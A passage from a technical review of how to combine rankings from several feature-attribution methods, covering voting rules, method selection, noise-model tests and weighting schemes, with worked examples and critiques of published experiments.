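Many theorems in this field concern the number of votes needed to recover the true ranking, and that number is far larger than the number of attribution methods available. With 20 features and $\phi = 0.5$, each method orders a neighbouring pair correctly two times in three. A single method gets 6.3 of the 19 neighbouring pairs wrong on average, a majority vote of three methods gets 4.9 wrong, and a majority vote of nine gets 2.8 wrong. It would take about 65 independent methods for majority voting to order all 19 pairs correctly with 95% probability.

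The full ranking is even harder to recover from short lists. Allouche and colleagues cite a proof that the number of votes needed to recover it grows exponentially if every voter names a fixed number of items without ordering them. A few top-five lists can support a shortlist, but not an order for the remaining features.

Liu and Moitra also note that a single outlying vote can badly corrupt the maximum-likelihood estimate. They construct an estimator that withstands arbitrary votes, but it assumes that fewer than a tenth of the votes are corrupt. With ten methods or fewer, one faulty method already reaches that share. The estimator also needs on the order of $(n/\varepsilon)^2$ rankings, where $n$ is the number of items and $\varepsilon$ is the corrupt share. For 20 features and a corrupt share of 5%, that is 160,000 rankings, before further factors.

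General error bounds are also too loose to be useful with so few voters. Berend and Kontorovich bound the error of the optimal vote by $e^{-\Phi/2}$, where $\Phi$ is the sum of $(p_l - \tfrac12)\,w_l$ over the voters. For accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, the bound is 0.69, while the exact error is 0.17. It is better to add up the cases directly, as in the three-voter example.

In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann accept the conclusion that larger groups are more reliable, but attribute the conclusion that huge groups are infallible to unjustified premises. Only the first conclusion is relevant to a vote among three to ten methods, and it assumes that the added methods are about as good as the existing ones. A few accurate methods can also do almost as well as many less accurate ones. If errors are independent, a majority vote among three methods that are each right 80% of the time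 is right 89.6% of the time, compared with 90.1% for nine methods that are each right 70% of the time.

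## Choosing which methods vote

Software libraries make it easy to run ten or more attribution methods on one model, and an engineer can let all of them vote or select a few. Including all of them requires no judgement about the methods and brings in the widest range of errors, some of which may cancel. Selecting a few keeps weak methods from making the combined ranking worse, but the engineer needs evidence about which methods are weak.

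### Accuracy against difference

A method can improve a vote by being accurate or by making different errors from the rest. Suppose methods A and B each have an error variance of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Method C is weaker, with a variance of 2.25. An equal average then has these error variances:

| Voters | C's errors uncorrelated with the others | C's errors correlated at 0.5 with both |
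|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A and B | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A and C | 0.81 | 1.19 |
| A, B and C | 0.65 | 0.98 |

If C's errors are uncorrelated with A's, C is a better partner for A than B is, even though B is more accurate than C. At a correlation of 0.5, adding C makes any vote worse. Adding C to A and B breaks even at a correlation of 0.375.

Zhou, Wu and Tang (2002), in *Ensembling Neural Networks*, derived a general test for dropping a member from an equal average. Let $E$ be the squared error of the average of $N$ members, $E_k$ the squared error of member $k$ alone, and $c_{ik}$ the average product of the errors of members $i$ and $k$. Dropping member $k$ does no harm if

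$$E \le \frac{2\sum_{i \neq k} c_{ik} + E_k}{2N - 1}.$$

In the right-hand column, the fraction (1.05) exceeds $E$ (0.98), so C should be removed. In the left-hand column, the fraction (0.45) is below $E$ (0.65), so C should stay. The formula counts a member's own error once and its overlap with each other member twice, so a weak but unusual method can be worth keeping. *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* shows that in large forecasting groups, accuracy and diversity trade off linearly.

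A popular shortcut is to keep the members with the best track records and ignore the overlap. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, describes this "select crowd" strategy, which suits pools of 30 to 100 people. In the example, it would pick A and B and miss the better pair. With ten attribution methods, the top few may all be versions of one formula.

Zhou and colleagues' test requires the members' errors, so an engineer can apply it only where the target ranking is known. They thought it took too much computation even for neural networks with known answers. Instead, they used a search algorithm to adjust the weight given to each network on validation data and kept the networks whose weight passed a threshold. They then averaged those networks equally, because using the weights for both selection and averaging tends to overfit. In most of their tests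 on twenty datasets, the smaller groups predicted better than popular ensembles that used every network.

### Early votes that admitted most methods

The main early evidence for a broad vote is Rieger and Hansen's experiment, in which the average of five gradient-based methods beat or tied the best single method on every network. But they left out LIME, which was the only method they tested that does not use gradients and scored lowest on three of the five networks.

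In another of their tests, averaging two methods worked better than averaging all five. Rieger and Hansen compared heatmaps with the regions that people had marked as important in ninety images. On ResNet101, the average of all five methods had a similarity of 0.63 to the human marks, the same as SmoothGrad alone. The average of SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse heatmap from a network's convolutional layers, scored 0.69. The pair also scored higher than the full average on ResNet50 (0.70 against 0.66) and slightly higher on VGG19 (0.65 against 0.64). The other three methods scored between 0.42 and 0.49. However, Rieger and Hansen used the same images to choose the pair and to score it, and what people consider important may not be what the network uses.

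Borisov, Meier and colleagues (2021) used more voters in *A Robust Unsupervised Ensemble of Feature-Based Explanations using Restricted Boltzmann Machines* and got a worse result. They averaged seven methods, plus the original image as an eighth voter, on 10,000 small photographs. The average did worse than the best single method on all three of their measures. On the segment-removal score that Rieger and Hansen had also used, LIME got 0.76 and the average got 0.70, which was also the mean score of the seven methods. Those seven scores spanned 0.13, while Rieger and Hansen's five voters were never more than about 0.06 apart on the same scale. Theory predicts that an equal average will do worse than the best method when the methods differ widely in quality.

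Borisov and colleagues also trained a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns how much weight to give each method from how well the methods agree. It matched LIME on the segment-removal score. In a few examples, its heatmaps stayed sharp after the team added fifteen maps of random noise to the vote. This is an easy test because random maps disagree with one another, whereas real methods can share an error. The team suggests selecting a few reliable methods as future work.

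Some researchers include every method but set a less demanding goal. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo, 2025) combines LIME, SHAP and Anchor, weighting them by three quality measures. The main goal is for the combined ranking to avoid the worst value on any measure. A method that came second of three on every measure would meet that goal without a vote. Including Anchor is also doubtful, since it returns a rule under which the prediction rarely changes, and Chatterjee and colleagues had to convert the rule into scores.

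### A vote among methods that pass a noise test

Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026) compared the two policies in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*. They ran ten attribution methods on ImageNet and three sets of medical images, using two networks, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. Eight of the methods pass signals backwards through the network: saliency, input × gradient, guided backpropagation, deconvolution, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two related versions of SHAP. The other two, occlusion and feature ablation, change the input. The team averaged the pixel scores within patches of 14 by 14 pixels and ranked the patches.

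They combined the rankings by simple averaging and by four voting rules: Borda, Kemeny, reciprocal rank fusion and Schulze. They ran each voting rule twice, once with all ten methods and once with only the smallest set of top methods whose rankings passed a test of a Mallows-type noise model.

To score a ranking, the team masked its top 20 patches with the average value of the dataset. Fidelity is the classification performance after masking, and a low value is good because masking important patches should do damage. Xu and colleagues define consistency as the percentage of predictions that change, but they mark lower values as better, so the figures are presumably the share that stay the same. These are the results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images:

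| Ranking | ImageNet, fidelity | ImageNet, consistency | DermaMNIST, fidelity | DermaMNIST, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Simple average | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Borda, all ten | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Borda, selected | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion, all ten | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion, selected | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
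| Schulze, all ten | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Schulze, selected | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Kemeny, all ten | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Kemeny, selected | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

On ImageNet fidelity, votes combining all ten methods scored worse than the best single method under every voting rule, while votes combining only selected methods scored better than it under every rule. Selection mattered more than the voting rule. It improved Schulze's score from 0.39 to 0.31, whereas the four rules were within 0.02 of each other after selection. On DermaMNIST, the votes combining selected methods scored better than the best single method on both measures.

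Xu and colleagues conclude that a vote among methods that satisfy the noise model "consistently provides an improvement over the best single explanation". Their ImageNet consistency scores, where lower is better, contradict this: the best single method scored 0.34, while three of the selected votes scored 0.37 and Kemeny scored 0.43. Consistency is arguably the more relevant measure for attribution, since it concerns only what the model predicts and not whether the prediction was correct. However, the 0.34 may be a misprint, because it equals the method's fidelity score, while in all 19 other rows of the team's results for the two datasets, consistency is 0.06 to 0.12 higher than fidelity.

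The gains also shrink or vanish on the team's other measures. When they masked everything except the top patches, fidelity on ImageNet was 0.62 for the best single method and for all eight votes. They also measured how much fidelity changed when they added salt-and-pepper noise to the DermaMNIST images, where a smaller change is better. The change was 0.033 for the best single method and 0.066 to 0.099 for the selected votes.

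### What the noise test can detect

The noise model describes distances from the true ranking, which nobody knows. Xu and colleagues therefore measure each method's distance from the vote's result. They collect these distances over many images and compare their distribution with the model's exponential form using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

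Such a test cannot detect an error that all the methods share. Suppose we swap the same two patches in every ranking of a group that passes. The voting rules treat all patches alike, so the two patches also change places in the combined ranking, and every distance stays the same. The group still passes, although every method now makes the same new mistake. A pass is therefore evidence about how the methods scatter around their own centre, but not about whether that centre is near the target ranking.

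The test may not detect the right kind of scatter either. Under the Mallows model, a ranking's probability falls exponentially with its distance from the centre, but many more rankings lie at moderate distances than close to the centre. *Consensus ranking under the exponential model* (2012) describes the distance as a sum of independent terms, one for each item but the last, and for long lists the distribution of such a sum is roughly bell-shaped. With 20 items and a dispersion of 0.5, the average distance is about 17, and the chance of a distance of zero is about three in a million. If Xu and colleagues compared the distances themselves with an exponential curve, as their description suggests, rankings that follow the Mallows model would fail the test.

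Fitting the curve to the same data also lets too many groups pass an uncorrected test, because a fitted curve lies closer to the data than a curve fixed in advance. Keutelian (1991), in *The Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test When Parameters Are Estimated From Data*, warns that the usual thresholds no longer apply when a parameter is estimated from the data, and describes a simulation that gives correct ones. Xu and colleagues do not mention a correction.

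Selection may therefore improve the vote simply because it keeps the top-ranked methods and drops the weakest, whether or not the noise test does anything useful. Xu and colleagues write that the vote starts to beat the best single method precisely when the group passes the test, but their published results cover only the full group and the selected one. A fairer comparison would include top groups of other sizes that fail the test. They also do not say which measure they used to rank the methods. If it was fidelity on the same test images, part of the gain comes from choosing and scoring methods on the same data.

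Xu and colleagues also ran an experiment on independence, the other assumption behind the voting rules. They trained separate models on separate parts of a dataset, explained each model with different attribution methods, and combined the results. Splitting the data made no meaningful difference compared with training all the models on the same data, and they conclude that a lack of independence does little harm. But the experiment varied the models' training data, not the attribution methods. Two methods that share a formula still share it when they explain different models, so the result is weak evidence about biases that come from the methods.

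### Choosing by agreement or by score

*Ensemble Pruning based on Objection Maximization with a General Distributed Framework* (2018) sorts earlier selection techniques into three families. Some order the ensemble members and keep the first few, some group similar members and remove some from each group, and some search for the subset with the best estimated performance. For attribution, the evidence a technique uses matters more than the family it belongs to.

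Agreement between rankings is the easiest evidence to obtain, since it requires no target ranking. Researchers in anomaly detection, who rank data points by how unusual they look, have developed several ways to use it. *Less is More* (2015) adds one ranking at a time, starting with those that correlate best with the current consensus, and discards any that do not improve the correlation. *Graph-based Selective Outlier Ensembles* (2018) links the rankings in a graph and keeps its most densely connected part, on the assumption that poor rankings have different errors and so form only small clusters.

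That assumption is doubtful for attribution. Eight of Xu and colleagues' ten methods work backwards through the network, so they could form the largest cluster whether or not they are right. In the four-input model of the first section, selection by agreement would remove saliency as the outlier, even though it was the only method that gave the exact order for small increases in the inputs.

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses faithfulness scores to select training data for a network that generates explanations. For each input, it first groups explanations with high cosine similarity and keeps one from each group, so that near-copies do not bias the result. It keeps the first one listed, though keeping the most accurate one would make more sense. It then discards every explanation that falls below a set quantile on any of ten faithfulness measures.

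Guo and colleagues justify using all ten by proving that one explanation is optimal on every measure if its summed scores track the effect of removing any set of items as closely as possible. Such an explanation may not exist, because different removals can require contradictory scores. In the four-input model, removing $x_4$ lowers the output by 7 and removing $x_2$ leaves it unchanged, so $x_4$ needs the higher score. But removing $x_1$ and $x_2$ together lowers the output by 24, and removing $x_1$ and $x_4$ together lowers it by 19, so $x_2$ needs the higher score.

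Different faithfulness measures can therefore rank different methods best. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that each of three common measures can reverse the others' ordering of two explanations. Two of these are sufficiency, which measures how much of the output remains when only the selected items are present, and comprehensiveness, which measures how much the output falls when they are removed. Suppose one explanation of the four-input model selects $x_1$ and another selects $x_3$. Alone, $x_1$ gives an output of 24 and $x_3$ gives 14, so $x_1$ scores higher on sufficiency. Removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 12 and removing $x_3$ lowers it by 14, so $x_3$ scores higher on comprehensiveness. A filter that combines many measures may discard the method that is best for the engineer's purpose, so it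 is better to select by the one measure that matches the target ranking's intervention.

Methods chosen for one model may also be wrong for another. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a comparison in which the order of eight attribution methods by performance varied markedly with the architecture, dataset and evaluation setting. In Rieger and Hansen's results, guided backpropagation was the best of six methods on ResNet50 and the worst on Inception.

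### A selection procedure

The following procedure selects methods by their contribution to the vote. It assumes the engineer can measure the target ranking on a sample of inputs, although measuring it on every input would be impractical.

1. State the intervention that defines the target ranking. Remove any method that estimates a different quantity and that matching settings cannot fix.
2. Measure the target ranking on a few hundred inputs, and split them at random into a selection half and a test half.
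3. Compute the average Kendall distance between every two methods. Where two methods share a formula and order nearly all pairs alike, keep only the one closer to the target on the selection half.
4. Start with the best single method on the selection half. Try adding each remaining method with equal weights, and keep the one that brings the combined ranking closest to the target. Repeat until no addition helps. Under Kemeny, add methods two at a time, because an equal vote of two cannot settle their disagreements.
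5. Compare the resulting vote with that best single method on the test half. Resample the inputs to see how much the difference varies, and use the vote only if its lead is clearly larger than this variation.
6. Repeat the procedure for each new model, type of data or intervention.

Step 4 would choose C as A's first partner in the uncorrelated example, whereas choosing by accuracy alone would give B. The test half in step 5 guards against choosing a vote that did well by luck. Five candidates allow 26 votes of two or more methods. Suppose none of these is truly better than the best single method, and each measured gain has a standard error of 0.01. If the 26 gains were independent, the largest would still average about 0.02. Real votes share members, so the average would be lower, but it could still be as large as many of the gains in Xu and colleagues' results.

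If nobody can measure the target ranking, the engineer can still take the first step, grouping the methods by formula and giving each group one vote. This prevents a set of near-identical methods from outvoting the rest. It gives no reason to expect the vote to beat the best single method, and the engineer would not know which method that is.

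## Setting the weights

After choosing which attribution methods vote, an engineer has to decide how much each vote counts. The simplest option is equal weights. The others are weighting each method by a measure of its quality, searching for the weights that score best on a chosen metric, and favouring methods that agree with the rest. *MESD* (2026), which proposes a measure of explanation fairness across groups of people, averages methods such as SHAP and LIME with weights that can be "user-specified or optimized".

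### Weights from a quality score

The formula that converts a quality score into a weight can matter as much as the score. Suppose three methods put neighbouring items in the right order 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. Weights proportional to these accuracies are 38%, 33% and 29%. Log-odds weights, which are the best choice if errors are independent, are 53%, 32% and 15%. In a Kemeny vote, the first set amounts to a plain majority vote, and the second returns the strongest method's ranking unchanged.

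Chatterjee and colleagues take their formulas from decision analysis. For each prediction of a random forest, they score LIME, SHAP and Anchor on faithfulness, stability and complexity. Faithfulness is the correlation between a feature's reciprocal position (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on) and how far the output moves when a baseline value replaces the feature. Stability is the Spearman correlation between a method's ranking and the one it gives after refitting to a noisy copy of the training data. One formula, TOPSIS, treats each method as a point with one coordinate per metric. It constructs an ideal point from the best value on each metric and a worst point from the worst values. If $S_l^+$ is method $l$'s distance from the ideal point and $S_l^-$ its distance from the worst point, its weight is

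$$w_l = \frac{S_l^-}{S_l^+ + S_l^-}.$$

The other formula, EDAS, uses distances above and below the average method.

Both formulas can exaggerate small differences. If there are two methods and one is slightly better on every metric, that method is the ideal point and the other is the worst point, so their weights are 1 and 0. EDAS gives the same weights. If there are three methods, one that comes last on every metric gets a weight of 0 under either formula, however close it is to the others.

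Chatterjee and colleagues tested the combined ranking on five datasets, with ten or fewer predictions per test. For each prediction they ranked the three methods and the combination from 1 (best) to 4. These are the average places with EDAS weights:

| Dataset | Faithfulness, combined | Faithfulness, best single method | Stability, combined | Stability, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 2.6 | 2.3 (SHAP) | 2.4 | 1.0 |
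| Taiwan credit | 2.2 | 2.2 (Anchor) | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| PAKDD2010 credit | 3.1 | 2.2 (Anchor and SHAP) | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Breast cancer | 2.3 | 1.8 (SHAP) | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Student depression | 2.1 | 2.2 (SHAP) | 3.3 | 1.1 |

The combination usually avoided last place, which was its stated goal. In 30 comparisons across both formulas and all three metrics, it came last once and tied for last once, both times on faithfulness for PAKDD2010. But SHAP was the most stable in every test. On faithfulness, the combination was significantly better than at least one single method in only one of the ten tests, and LIME and SHAP were too in that test.

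Its best results were on complexity, which doesn't measure whether the order is right. The complexity formula uses the reciprocals and the standard deviation of all the positions in a ranking. These are the same for every ranking without ties, even a reversed one, so only ties can change the score. When the team replaced its weighted sum with a Condorcet vote on pairs, the combination came last on complexity on all five datasets, perhaps because the two rules handle ties differently.

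The tests also favour the combination, because they evaluate it with the same metrics, on the same predictions, that were used to set the weights. Evaluating it with a measure not used to set the weights would be fairer.

Banegas-Luna, Martínez-Cortés and Pérez-Sánchez (2023), in *Fighting the disagreement in Explainable Machine Learning with consensus*, weight attributions by the accuracy of the model being explained. They multiply normalised attributions by $(2\,\mathrm{AUC} - 1)^2$, where an AUC of 0.5 means the model is guessing. For methods that explain single predictions, they also multiply by a similar factor for the predicted probability. These factors make sense for combining explanations of several models to learn about the data, but they do not help to choose between SHAP and LIME on one prediction, since both get the same factors. A low AUC also does not necessarily mean that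 the explanations are inaccurate, because an attribution method can correctly describe how a model reaches a wrong answer.

### Fitting the weights to a metric

Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, search directly for the weights that score best. Their approach works for any metric of the form

$$Q(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|\gamma_1 \phi - \gamma_2\bigr\|^2 .$$

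Here $\phi$ is the list of attribution scores, $\gamma_1$ extracts a quantity from the scores, and $\gamma_2$ is the value that quantity should have. Lower values of $Q$ are better. Infidelity, one such metric, alters a random part of the input, adds up the scores of the altered features ($\gamma_1\phi$), and compares the sum with the measured change in the output ($\gamma_2$). Average sensitivity also has this form, with the explanation of a slightly altered input as $\gamma_2$.

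Now let $e_i = \gamma_1\phi_i - \gamma_2$ be the error of method $i$ on one such comparison. The weights sum to 1, so the error of the weighted average is the weighted average of the errors, and

$$Q(\phi^w) = \sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j\, M_{ij}, \qquad M_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[\,e_i \cdot e_j\,].$$

Each diagonal entry of $M$ is one method's score on the metric, and each off-diagonal entry measures how far two methods err together. For sensitivity, $e_i$ is the change in method $i$'s scores between the input and its altered copy. Minimising this sum over non-negative weights that add up to 1 is a quadratic program, which standard software solves reliably because any local minimum is also a global one. Adding the matrices of several metrics lets the same program handle them all at once.

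The fitted weights do at least as well as the best single method on the data used for fitting, because the options compared include giving that method all the weight. This guarantee applies only to the fitted metric on those data, and only to the scores, not to the order produced by sorting them.

The four-input model from the first section shows the difference. The target ranking when we set each input to zero is $x_3, x_1, x_4, x_2$. SHAP gives $x_1, x_3, x_4, x_2$, and saliency gives $x_4, x_3$, then a tie. (Saliency measures small changes and would not normally qualify for this vote.) Position errors also fit Decker and colleagues' class of metrics:

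| Position error | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Saliency | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −2 | 7.5 |

The products of the two methods' errors sum to −0.5. With weight $w$ on SHAP, the squared error of the mean positions is therefore $2w^2 + 7.5(1-w)^2 - w(1-w)$, which is lowest at $w = 0.76$.

| Weights (SHAP, saliency) | Squared error of mean positions | Ranking after sorting | Kendall distance to target |
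|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 2.00 | $x_1, x_3, x_4, x_2$ | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.13 | $x_3$ and $x_4$ tied, $x_1, x_2$ | 1.5 |
| 0.76 and 0.24 (fitted) | 1.40 | $x_1, x_3, x_4, x_2$ | 1 |
| 0.58 and 0.42 | 1.75 | $x_3, x_1, x_4, x_2$ | 0 |

The fitted weights reduce the squared error by 30% but leave the ranking the same as SHAP's. Weights of 0.58 and 0.42 have a larger squared error but give the target ranking. An engineer who needs a ranking should therefore also compare candidate weights by Kendall distance, on inputs not used in the fitting.

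### How far the fitted weights carry over

An engineer can estimate $M$ only from a limited number of random perturbations, so the fitted weights $\hat w$ differ from the best ones, $w^*$. Decker and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$Q(\phi^{\hat w}) - Q(\phi^{w^*}) \le C\sqrt{\frac{4\ln(16k/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $k$ is the number of methods and $m$ the number of perturbations. Four times as many perturbations halve the bound, while going from seven methods to seventy raises it by only 14%.

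The bound is too loose to justify the team's sample size. The constant $C$ is at least five times the largest squared error that any method can make on one perturbation. With seven methods, 50 perturbations and 95% confidence, the bound is at least 3.9 times that squared error. $Q$ can never exceed that squared error, so the bound rules nothing out until the number of perturbations, $m$, reaches about 770.

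The experiments are more informative. Decker and colleagues fitted separate weights for each of 500 ImageNet photographs, using 50 perturbations, and measured the result on 200 fresh ones. Seven gradient-based methods took part, or six for MLP-Mixer. The table gives average sensitivity, where lower is better:

| Network | Best single method | Plain mean | Weights fitted to sensitivity | Weights fitted to infidelity |
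|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.515 | 0.596 | 0.424 | 0.644 |
| AlexNet | 0.430 | 0.480 | 0.349 | 0.535 |
| ResNet18 | 0.483 | 0.529 | 0.410 | 0.471 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.747 | 0.586 | 0.505 | 0.792 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.554 | 0.663 | 0.473 | 0.696 |

On VGG16, the weights fitted to sensitivity scored 18% lower (better) than the best single method, guided backpropagation, while the plain mean scored 16% higher. The team also tested infidelity on five networks with a different set of methods. On all five, weights fitted to infidelity did better than the best single method and the plain mean did worse, though only narrowly on one.

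Part of this gain may come from choosing weights separately for each image. The best single method in the table is the same for all 500 photographs, but a method's fitted weight often ranged from near 0 to near 1 between photographs. A stricter test would use the same 50 perturbations to pick one method for each photograph, but Decker and colleagues do not report such a test.

The gain also depends on which metric the weights are fitted to. Weights fitted to infidelity gave worse sensitivity than the plain mean on four of the five networks. Fitting to both metrics usually gives a reasonable compromise, but it removes the guarantee on each. On a set of blood-cell images, the compromise had worse infidelity (11.80) than saliency alone (11.60).

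Sensitivity is a poor choice as the only metric because it does not measure accuracy. It also takes more computation than infidelity, since every method must be run on every altered copy of the input. On VGG16, fitting took about 23 seconds per image with sensitivity and 0.8 seconds with infidelity.

Adding more methods to the vote helped only up to a point. On ResNet18, sensitivity fell from 0.52 with two methods to 0.43 with three and 0.41 with five, and stayed at that level as more were added. Combining three gradient-based methods with three perturbation-based ones gave a sensitivity of 0.46, compared with 0.65 and 0.49 for the two groups separately.

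These tests date from 2024 and cover only image classifiers. The next section is about language models, where researchers have tried weighting on circuit edges, the connections between a model's components.

### Different metrics favour different methods

Because faithfulness measures can rank methods differently, the choice of metric can also decide which method gets most of the weight. Shanklin and colleagues construct a small case. A model takes four yes/no features and gives an output of 20 when all are present. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations then score as follows, with the best value in each row in bold:

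| Criterion | Scores 12, 3, 2, 1 | Scores 2, 4, 3, 1 | Scores 2, 1, 4, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, removing one feature at a time (lower is better) | **0** | 25.5 | 28 |
| Fall in output when only the top two features remain (lower is better) | 19 | **13** | 14 |
| Fall in output when the top two features are absent (higher is better) | 14 | 15 | **19** |

If these explanations came from three attribution methods, each criterion would favour a different method. The first explanation scores best on infidelity and matches the target ranking for removing one feature at a time. The third scores best on the last criterion, comprehensiveness, and reverses four of the six pairs in that ranking. But removing its top two features together lowers the output by 19, compared with 14 for the first explanation's top two.

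In Decker and colleagues' results for ResNet18, weights fitted to infidelity, one measure of faithfulness, also did worse than a single method on another measure. They removed the 10% of pixels that each explanation ranked highest and measured the drop in the network's confidence, where a larger drop is better. The drop was 3.09 for guided backpropagation alone and 2.66 for the weights fitted to infidelity. The weights fitted to sensitivity did best, at 3.36, although sensitivity does not measure faithfulness.

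Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts do not mean that one criterion is correct and the others are faulty. Defining a criterion requires deciding how to interpret the explanation as a claim about the model, which altered inputs to test that claim with, and how to combine the results. The general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle any of these choices, so they depend on what the explanation is for.

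Their case study is the notice that a US lender must send to a rejected applicant, stating the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the model's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley method splits the joint effect equally, assigning 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors.

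If the notice is meant to help applicants find errors in their records, a lender has reason to weight methods by how well they predict the effect of correcting one factor. This criterion can fail too. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit. The engineer should choose the metric that comes closest to the intervention that defines the target ranking, and should do so before looking at which methods it favours.

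### Weights from agreement

Agreement between methods can determine both which methods vote and how much weight each one gets. *AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) weights each method by its average agreement with all the methods in the vote. One of its agreement measures, case alignment, checks whether examples with similar explanations under one method also have similar explanations under another.

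There is a good argument for this if the methods err independently. Two methods with accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$ on a pair of items then agree with probability

$$a_{ij} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j).$$

As long as the other methods are better than chance, a more accurate method agrees with them more often. With accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the average agreements are 0.59, 0.58 and 0.55. That is the right order, but the resulting weights are almost equal. With three methods it is possible to recover the accuracies themselves, because the formula rearranges to

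$$(2p_1-1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}.$$

Here the right-hand side is $0.24 \times 0.12 / 0.08 = 0.36$, which gives $p_1 = 0.8$.

The calculation gives very wrong accuracies when two methods share their errors. Suppose methods 1 and 2 are copies of each other with an accuracy of 0.6, and method 3 is independent with an accuracy of 0.8. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with method 3 on 56% of pairs. The formula then gives the copies an accuracy of 1.00 and method 3 an accuracy of 0.56.

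Simple agreement weights have the same fault in a milder form. Suppose three of five methods share a formula and agree with one another at 0.9, while all other pairs agree at 0.3. Pirie and colleagues' average, which includes each method's perfect agreement with itself, is 0.68 for the three related methods and 0.44 for the other two. Weighting by these averages gives the related group 70% of the total weight, compared with 60% in an equal vote. The weights don't depend on which methods are right, so they favour whichever group of similar methods is largest.

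In tests, AGREE did not beat the best single method. Pirie and colleagues used each combined explanation to set the importance of features in a nearest-neighbour predictor, assuming that a better explanation gives better predictions. For explanations of single predictions, the case-alignment version beat a plain average of ranks on six of eight datasets. It tied with the best of the five single methods for each dataset on three datasets and lost on five. The test is weak, however, because a predictor that treated all features alike did at least as well as AGREE on six of the eight datasets. The weights cancel out of the published formula for the weighted average, presumably because of a misprint.

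In *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI* (2025), Pirie replaced agreement with robustness, arguing that agreement captured robustness only indirectly. The new version moves step by step from the explained example towards another example of the same class that lies near the boundary with a different class. At each step, it records how similar the input and its explanation still are to the originals. A method is robust if the two similarity curves stay close together and have a similar shape, and more robust methods get more weight. Using real neighbouring examples to guide the path makes the altered inputs more realistic than random noise would.

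Pirie then used infidelity to compare this weighting with the plain mean, the median and the single most robust method. The weighted average and the plain mean consistently did best, and performed similarly when the methods were about equally robust. Robustness weights avoid the bias towards large groups, but these results don't show a clear gain over equal weights, and a robust method can still be wrong.

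### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Economists have compared equal and estimated weights for decades because they often combine several forecasts of the same quantity. In 2004, James Stock and Mark Watson named the "forecast combination puzzle". *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) quotes their definition, the "repeated finding that simple combination forecasts outperform sophisticated adaptive combination methods". This is a puzzle because an optimal scheme can choose equal weights, so it should never do worse than they do. Work on the problem continues, for example in *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026).

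The main explanation is that the optimal weights are unknown, and estimates of them contain errors. For two methods, let $V$ be the variance of the combined error, $w$ the weight on the better method and $w^*$ its optimal value. Then

$$V(w) = V(w^*) + D\,(w - w^*)^2,$$

where $D$ is the variance of the difference between the two methods' errors. Equal weights miss the optimum by $w^* - 0.5$. Estimated weights do better on average only if their typical error, as a root mean square, is smaller than that.

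Each row below is for two methods with uncorrelated errors. In the first, the methods are almost equally good, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.1, and the best weights are 0.55 and 0.45. The second repeats the earlier case of standard deviations of 1 and 2, where the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2. In both cases, suppose the estimated weight is too high by 0.2 half the time and too low by 0.2 the other half.

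| Standard deviations | Better method alone | Equal weights | Best weights | Estimated weights | Halfway between estimated and equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.553 | 0.548 | 0.636 | 0.571 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

In the first row, perfect weights would reduce the variance by only 0.005, and estimation error adds far more than that. In the second row, perfect weights would reduce the variance much more, so estimated weights still do much better than equal ones despite the same estimation error, but only as well as the better method alone. Moving the estimated weights halfway towards equal weights helps in both rows, and in the second the vote then does slightly better than the better method.

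If the errors are normally distributed and the engineer estimates the weight by least squares, she needs about 110 independent measurements in the first case, but only a handful in the second, before the estimate is typically as close to the optimum as 0.5 is.

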